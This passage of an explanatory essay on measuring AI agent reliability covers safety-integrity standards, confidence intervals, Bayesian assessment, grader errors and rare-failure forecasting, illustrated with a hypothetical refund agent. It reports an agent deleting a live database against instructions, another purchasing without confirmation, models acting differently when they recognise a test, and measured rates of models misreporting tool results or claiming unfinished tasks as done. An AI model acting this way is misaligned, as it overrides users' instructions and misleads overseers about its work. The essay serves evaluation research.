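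One of those other rules, which matters at least as much as the number, requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. A shop that adopted this rule would ensure that no single wrong action by its agent could send money to a stranger, for example by having a separate program compare the payee with the original payer.

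Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excluded software faults. Daniels and Tudor report a warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that developing a program to one of the standard's levels does not give the program a failure rate. The FAA relies instead on what it calls development assurance, a planned search for errors in requirements, design and code that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. Quoting 10⁻⁹ as the measured failure rate of flight software would therefore be a mistake.

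### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 covers safety functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades them by four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. The standard limits the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for all others. *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), an article by the testing and certification company Intertek, reproduces these limits from the 2010 edition.

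| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that receives one demand a year and fails on a tenth of demands has about one dangerous failure every ten years, or 88,000 hours.

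The refund agent handles about 11 cases an hour, averaged over the whole year, so its limit should be compared with the hourly column. One failure a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than ten times the rate level 1 allows. This seems reasonable for a failure that costs money and injures nobody. Using the agent's per-case limit of 1 in 100,000 instead would make it look as strict as the lowest figure for level 4.

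The bottom of the level 4 band is also the lowest target the standard allows for a single safety system. (Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as a probability below 10⁻⁵, but the band runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.) A draft of the third edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both lower limits and explains that they represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Some buyers have asked for lower rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousandth of the lowest hourly target the standard allows.

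The draft also concedes that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by software design faults. It still allows developers to claim the target figure if they meet all the standard's requirements. A safety integrity level for software may therefore reflect how carefully developers built the software, even though nobody has observed the failure rate in the table.

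The draft divides AI software technology into three classes. The standard applies unchanged to the first class, and to the second with extra requirements from a separate specification. It does not apply to software in the third class, although the integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the IEC's final text (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published edition.

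### Why severity needs its own limits

Ranking two agents by a single success rate can put them in the wrong order. One agent might fail on 500 of the shop's 100,000 cases, each time by handing an easy case to staff. Another might fail on 100, and in 20 of those it would pay a stranger. The second agent has the better success rate, 99.9% against 99.5%, but it exceeds the limit on serious failures by a factor of 20.

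Rabanser and colleagues report that, in real use, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A benchmark that records only success or failure would count each as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

To capture the difference, the researchers measure how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and separately how much harm the violations do. Harm counts as 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. They combine the two as

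safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average harm of those violations).

They keep this score out of their overall average because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But the score can hide the same risk. An agent that does high harm on 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does low harm on 4%, so the two measurements are more informative separately than multiplied together. The weights contribute to the problem, since they treat high harm as only four times as bad as low harm, whereas the FAA's limit for minor failures is a million times its limit for catastrophic ones.

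The shop can avoid choosing weights by setting a limit for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Tolerable number a year | Limit per case |
|---|---|---|
| Needless handover to staff | 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Wrong amount to the right customer | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Money to the wrong person | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

An agent has to meet each of the three limits separately. The refund calculator alone exceeds the middle limit. At its failure rate of 0.39%, it would produce about 390 wrong amounts a year even if the agent made no mistakes.

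## Estimating a failure rate from test runs

To find out whether its agent meets the limit for each kind of failure, the shop can run the agent on test cases and count the failures. This works well for failures that the shop can tolerate often, such as needless handovers to staff. For payments to the wrong person, which the shop can tolerate at most once a year, this method requires more test cases than the number of real cases the shop handles in a year.

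### The uncertainty around a count

Suppose the shop picks 200 refund cases at random from its normal traffic and runs the agent once on each, in a copy of its systems where no money moves. The agent needlessly hands 4 cases to staff. The best single estimate of its failure rate is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, which equals the limit of 1 in 50. Another 200 cases would probably give a different count, so the shop also needs a range of plausible rates.

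If the cases are independent and each fails with probability p, the number of failures in n cases follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly c failures = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] · pᶜ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

From this, statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range found by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Researchers who report intervals for AI models mostly use a shortcut that replaces the binomial distribution with the bell-shaped normal one. If p̂ is the observed rate, the interval is

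p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The table compares the shortcut with two other methods. The exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, excludes a failure rate only if that rate would give less than a 2.5% chance of at least as many failures as were observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of at most as many. Wilson's method is an approximation that calculates the spread of results at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate.

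| Failures in 200 cases | Normal shortcut | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.88% | 0% to 1.83% |
| 1 | −0.48% to 1.48% | 0.09% to 2.78% | 0.01% to 2.75% |
| 4 | 0.06% to 3.94% | 0.78% to 5.03% | 0.55% to 5.04% |

If the agent has no failures in 200 cases, the shortcut gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. With one failure, the range includes negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the range misses the true rate by simulating tests of models with true success rates from 0% to 100%. On tests of 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

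The error is much larger than that average near the ends of the scale, where a reliable agent's failure rate should be. An agent that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 100 cases without a failure, and the shortcut then gives an interval of 0% to 0%, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval, because exact intervals are on average wider than they need to be. For a safety limit, an interval that is slightly too wide is probably better than one that is slightly too narrow. By either method, the shop can't tell from 4 failures in 200 cases whether the agent meets its limit on handovers. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases.

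### Thirty runs of one case are not thirty cases

It is tempting to get more data by running each case many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what this can achieve. Let V be the variance of the success probability between cases, and W the average variance between runs of the same case. With n cases and K runs of each,

variance of the estimated rate = (V + W/K) / n.

More runs per case reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each case twice cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds, and only adding more cases can reduce the remaining third.

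Systems A and B from the comparison of consistency are the two extremes. Suppose the shop runs each on 100 messages, 30 times per message, and counts 300 failures in 3,000 runs for each. If it treats the runs as independent, it will report a failure rate of 10%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. That margin is right for B, which has the same chance of failing on every message. A always fails on the same messages, so its 3,000 runs give no more information than 100 runs, one per message, and the correct margin is 5.9 points.

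The mistake is worse when nothing fails. If an agent behaves like A and passes 100 messages 30 times each, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If the shop had run 3,000 different messages once each without a failure, it could have ruled out rates above 0.1%.

Different test cases can also be related to each other. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error, which determines the margin, tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Fifty refund requests about the same late delivery van would have a similar effect on the shop's test.

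Setting the temperature to zero removes all variation between runs, but it doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, and V, the variance between questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, so the tester gains nothing and can no longer improve the estimate with repeated runs.

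To compare two versions of its agent, the shop should run both on the same cases and analyse the difference case by case. Cases that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so pairing the results makes the difference easier to measure. By Miller's formula, if the two versions' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. These methods are decades old, but *evalci*, a library that applies them to language models, appeared only in 2026. Its documentation paper, *evalci* (2026), notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

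### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the shop now tests for serious failures, payments to the wrong person, and finds none. An agent with a true failure rate of p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any rate at which such a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

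(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence the number is 4.6.

After 3,000 clean cases, the shop can therefore say only that fewer than 1 case in 1,000 ends in a serious failure. At 100,000 cases a year, there could still be almost 100 payments to strangers, but the owners would tolerate only one. The table shows how many clean cases each of the shop's limits requires.

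| Failure | Limit per case | Clean cases, 95% confidence | Clean cases, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless handover to staff | 1 in 50 | 150 | 230 |
| Wrong amount to the right customer | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Money to the wrong person | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The last row amounts to three years of the shop's traffic, or more than four and a half years at the higher confidence level. An annex to IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. In its table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, demonstrating safety integrity level 4 at 95% confidence requires 300,000 demands without a failure.

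An agent that meets the limit could easily fail this test. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a serious failure. An agent that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance, and an agent would need a rate of about 1 in 2.8 million to have a 90% chance. The shop could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need about 474,000 cases, or 630,000 if it allowed two.

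Nuclear regulators faced this difficulty with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The original requirement was a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported it, so the assessors reviewed the whole plant again and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Representative testing later supported the relaxed figure with high confidence. Supporting it at 99% confidence requires 4,602 demands without a failure.

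### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The owners might prefer to know the chance that next year will pass without a serious failure. A confidence level does not give them this, but Bayesian statistics can, because it treats the failure rate as uncertain. An assessor starts with a belief about the rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini carry out the calculation for a program that runs continuously and has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. Its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They model an assessor who knows nothing about λ by treating all its values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, each value has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by then. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the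 average over all values of λ:

∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀).

A program that has run for any period without failing therefore has an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. For the refund agent, we can count cases instead of hours. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the chance that the next 100,000 will also have none is about 3%. After 300,000, it is 75%.

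By the same formula, an assessor who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure must first watch it do so, which takes 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies, since a million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance that one copy can run for two. In the same year as Littlewood and Strigini, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the failure rates required of life-critical software are too low to demonstrate by testing.

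Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is unrealistic, since no real assessor is so ignorant. But they show that with a more informed prior, nearly all the confidence in the program has to come from the prior, not from the testing. In their example, an assessor tests a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts the chance at 45.8% before the testing.

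A developer's record could in principle justify a strong prior. But if the assessor starts out knowing nothing about the developer, and all of its last n products met their targets, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the new product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically. They mention that British nuclear guidelines avoided the problem by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands.

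### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert who cannot specify a complete prior may still be able to state a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure." Bishop and colleagues describe assessors who were reasonably sure that a system's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 but, to be safe, claimed only that it was below 1 in 1,000. The researchers wanted to know when this reasoning is valid. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, they consider every prior that fits the expert's statement and use the one that gives the worst result.

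Suppose the expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is no higher than y. In the worst case before any testing, that probability is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. This is always larger than the doubt x, so the expert must be very confident for the informal reasoning to work. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true probability was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

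A clean test changes this a great deal, because a system that always fails could not have passed. After n clean demands, the worst case puts the doubt at some lower rate z:

probability of failure on the next demand = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. A very high z would probably have caused a failure in the test, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst value lies in between.

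For the refund agent, y is the limit of 1 in 100,000. The table gives the worst-case average number of serious failures a year for different levels of confidence that the agent meets the limit.

| Confidence before testing | No tests | 3,000 clean cases | 30,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Someone who is 90% confident beforehand can therefore use 3,000 clean cases to support a claim of 2.3 failures a year, instead of the 100 that the test supports by itself. The worst case here is a 10% chance, before testing, that the agent fails on about 1 case in 2,800. However, somebody has to justify the 90%, and it is hard to see what evidence would do so for a new agent built on a new model. Assuming the 90% without evidence would mean assuming most of the conclusion.

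The result never falls below y, however long the test, because the worst case puts all of the expert's confidence at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit for experts who see some chance that the program has no faults. With enough failure-free demands, the estimated failure probability can then become arbitrarily low. An expert might think the refund calculator could be fault-free, especially if its code has been proved correct. That is much less plausible for the agent. When a model samples its words, every token has some probability, so a sequence that pays a stranger is unlikely but possible unless other software blocks it.

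The amount of extra testing this conservative approach requires depends on what the expert states. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the approach with ordinary Bayesian inference for the claim that a system has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An ordinary Bayesian assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A conservative assessor, who keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and assumes the worst within each range, needs 46,861.

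A single failure during the test raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320 demands, and a second raises them to 13,855 and 75,760. These figures apply if repairing the fault leaves the reliability unchanged. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record than to repair the fault and restart the count from zero, as developers would prefer. For some prior beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for one failure.

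### When more success means less confidence

These calculations all assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. Its model adds one parameter, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the ordinary failure probability p, the results are independent. If it is 1, a system either passes every test or fails every one, so its chance of passing all n tests is 1 − p, however large n is. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing 3,000 tests, compared with 5% if the results were independent.

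In the main example, three assessors with different priors want to show that a reactor protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Each allows a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. At first, their conservative confidence rises with each clean test, almost as fast as if they had ruled out clustering. It then levels off and eventually falls towards zero as the clean tests continue.

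The reason is that even a very good system should fail eventually if it has any faults. When the run of successes becomes long enough, a better explanation is that the test cannot produce failures or cannot detect them. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be too easy, or that the person or program grading the results may be missing failures. The conservative assessor assumes that if the test is flawed in either way, the system is worse than required.

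The fall towards zero depends on that worst case and on a prior that rules out a faultless system. Preliminary results suggest that the doubt has much less effect if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system. It also found that a test with no failures sometimes gives less confidence than a test with a few. This makes sense because a few scattered failures show that the test can detect them.

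Before trusting 3,000 clean cases, the shop could plant 300 payments to wrong accounts among the results and see whether its grading program flags them. If the program catches all 300, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those planted. This test gives no assurance about other kinds of error.

### Tests that do not match real use

A bound from testing applies to real use only if the shop chose each test case with the probability it has in real traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A shop that tested only household customers would learn nothing about its calculator's failure rate for business customers, which is twelve times as high.

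The stricter the limit, the more complete the sample has to be. If the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 requests, an agent would exceed it by always failing on a single kind of case that makes up more than 1 in 100,000 requests. With the shop's traffic, that includes anything that happens twice a year, such as a refund to the estate of a customer who has died. A test team that writes its own cases will probably leave some of these out. Random sampling from real traffic avoids that bias, though a sample of 3,000 would still miss most of these rare kinds of case. Testers can also seek out rare cases and correct for their overrepresentation when they calculate the failure rate.

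A change of model also invalidates the result. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini add that even a repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount. If the shop switches models every year, it can never finish a test that needs three years of traffic. The agent's surroundings change too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because databases move, tools change their formats and an agent's reliability may decline unnoticed.

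An AI model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a new version of the refund agent pays strangers less often than the old version in the shop's tests, but also writes more often that it is probably being tested. The new version may be more careful in general, or only when it recognises a test. The test results can't show which, so the measured failure rate may not match the rate in real use.

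Ordinary software can react to a test environment too, but a model can infer that it is being tested from small details, such as customers with implausible names or an order history that began yesterday. The shop would get better evidence by testing the agent on copies of real requests, with the payment tool disconnected in a way the agent can't see. More test cases would not help, because the agent could pass 300,000 of them and still fail more often in real use.

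### Errors in the answer key

The person or program that grades test runs sometimes makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, which originally had 50 airline tasks. They report that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of these tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If the grader marked correct work as a failure on all 24, a perfect agent would have a measured failure rate of 48%.

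Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents had considerably higher success rates on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better on the sound tasks. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and says it is confident, but the answer key is wrong.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) checked a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. Wilson's method puts the share of faulty tasks between 28% and 41%. BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of the 68 in a later update. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to look for errors in 168 benchmarks. The program flagged major problems in 137 of 500 tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but in only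 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It flagged none in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The program can be wrong too, but the differences suggest that careful construction helps.

Grading errors can also make an agent look better than it is. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the correct response is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns nothing passes these tasks. That agent succeeded on 38% of the airline set, beating an agent built on GPT-4o.

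Let f be the share of correct results that the grader marks as failures, and m the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If the true failure rate is p,

measured failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

When p is small, the measured rate is close to p(1 − m) + f, so it cannot fall much below f however good the agent is. Suppose the refund agent meets its limit exactly and the grader wrongly flags 1 correct case in 1,000. If the grader misses no real failures, it will flag about 303 of 300,000 cases, and only about 3 of those will be serious failures. Without further checks, the agent would appear about a hundred times worse than it is.

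Staff can remove this floor by reviewing the flagged cases, since there are only 303. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an automated review that used two models to determine whether an agent error or a benchmark error caused each failed τ-bench run, based on the transcript, the company policy and the answer key. But a review of failed runs cannot find failures that the grader passed, which are among the other 299,697 cases.

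If the grader misses a random tenth of serious failures, the shop can compensate by running about 333,000 clean cases instead of 300,000. More cases will not help if the grader misses every failure of a particular kind. For example, a grader that compares the payee's name but not the account number would pass every payment to a stranger with the same name as the customer.

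## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The shop would need 300,000 test cases without a failure to show that its agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 case in 100,000. Researchers can manage with far fewer by extrapolating from cases in which the model came close to failing, or by testing mostly dangerous cases and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. An organisation can also deploy the system and count the failures, if it can tolerate them. Each approach relies on an assumption in place of the missing tests, and all three assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

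### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the agent succeeded. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so an agent that paid the right customer may have had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a billion chance of paying someone else. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem of estimating such a chance when it is too small for the output to appear in random samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for forecasting rare behaviors in models that handle far more queries in use than in testing.

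They start by measuring, for each test query, the probability p that the model produces the bad output. If the bad output is one particular text, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Otherwise they sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones. They then convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

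ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, and converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

If p is written as 10^−d, the line implies that d shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the shop measures p for 1,000 customer messages. The highest probability of paying the wrong person is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast.

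| Messages at least this dangerous | d | Probability of paying the wrong person | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Among a year's 100,000 messages, the most dangerous would have about a 1 in 60 chance of causing the agent to send money to the wrong person. Adding up the probabilities for all the messages gives an average of about 0.13 serious failures a year, well below the owners' limit of one. A test of 1,000 messages with no failures could rule out only rates above 300 failures a year.

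However, the forecast depends on very few measurements. It would rise to 0.49 failures a year if the highest probability in the test had been about 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000, and fall to 0.03 if it had been about 1 in 32,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

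The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually about right but occasionally very wrong. Its forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time.

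The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries would produce the bad output, which is closer to what the shop wants to know. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. With an error that large, the shop's 0.13 failures a year could be anywhere from 0.007 to 2.7, so the shop could not use the forecast to show that the agent meets its limit.

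For a more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted the harmful ones, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed text. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of 1.5. But the probabilities in this test must have been much higher, because answers with a probability below 1 in 100 rarely appear in 100 samples.

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, and the second set was at most a thousand times as large as the first. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. I see a more basic limit in the method's assumption that the worst cases are more extreme versions of cases already in the test. More mathematics would not remove this limit.

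A refund to the estate of a customer who has died may follow separate rules. If the sample contains no such request, the shop can't learn about it from the ten highest scores. The shop would also have to decide in advance which outputs to score, and an agent can misdirect a payment through a series of actions that nobody thought to include.

### Testing mostly dangerous cases

If testers know where failures are likely, they can test those cases more often than they occur and then reduce their weight in the calculation. Statisticians call this importance sampling. As before, Q(x) is the probability of request x in real use, and v(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it. If the testers instead choose x with probability T(x), then

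estimated failure rate = average over the test cases of v(x) · Q(x)/T(x),

where v(x) is 1 for each observed failure and 0 for each success. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can include every request on which the agent can fail.

Suppose 1% of customers ask the shop to send their refund to an account other than the one they paid from. The shop tests 3,000 of these requests and 3,000 ordinary ones.

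| Kind of request | Share of real use | Share of test | Weight | Payments to the wrong person | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different account | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 6 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 6 × 0.02 ÷ 6,000, or 1 in 50,000, which means two serious failures a year. A random sample of 6,000 requests would have contained only about 60 of the dangerous kind, and would have had an 89% chance of showing no failures.

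Six failures are still too few for a precise estimate, and the exact method gives a range of 0.7 to 4.4 failures a year from these requests. The estimate also depends on the 1% share of customers who ask for a different account, and it doubles if the share is 2%.

The zero in the second row is a bigger problem because, even after 3,000 clean cases, ordinary requests could still cause up to 99 serious failures a year. One failure in those cases would have added 33 to the estimate. Oversampling measures the danger testers already suspect. To claim a low total, the shop needs a separate reason to believe that ordinary requests are safe, such as a program that blocks payments to any new account unless the customer asked for one.

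### Finding the dangerous cases by computer

Testers may not know which inputs are dangerous, so several research teams have automated the search. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the top choice of very small language models. They used about 4 billion runs per setting to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity.

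Wu and Hilton still saw a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if the search finds nothing. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. Their experiments covered only single tokens and artificial inputs, which are much simpler than the behavior of an agent that issues refunds.

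Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Random sampling would need about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value. But the failures clustered at particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, made 82% of its errors when one fraction was 2/7. Their program learns from each round of failures which values to test more often, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. With it, they also found that models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ in failure rate by a factor of 2.4.

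The program needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. They were also able to list every version of each problem, about 100,000 in all, but nobody can list every message a customer might write.

The other source of rare failures is the model's random choice of words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. The method alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate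 probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and covers only one query at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording of a query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 produces a fairly bad result, 1 in 10 of those produces a worse one, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of five such stages gives 1 in 100,000, though each stage only requires finding something that happens 1 time in 10. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to measure how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, using only the models' replies and sometimes as few as 200 runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)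 also multiplies probabilities in stages, and proposes better ways to score such estimates when they span many orders of magnitude.

Stages work well for long answers because length comes in degrees, but a payment to a stranger either happens or doesn't, so the shop would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came to making one. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

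### Counting failures in real use

Real traffic already has the right mix of inputs, so nobody has to model it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed failure rates from real traffic so far. The OpenAI team used a language model to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

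The researchers also forecast GPT-5.4's rates before examining how it behaved in use. They took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
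| Claims to have finished a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

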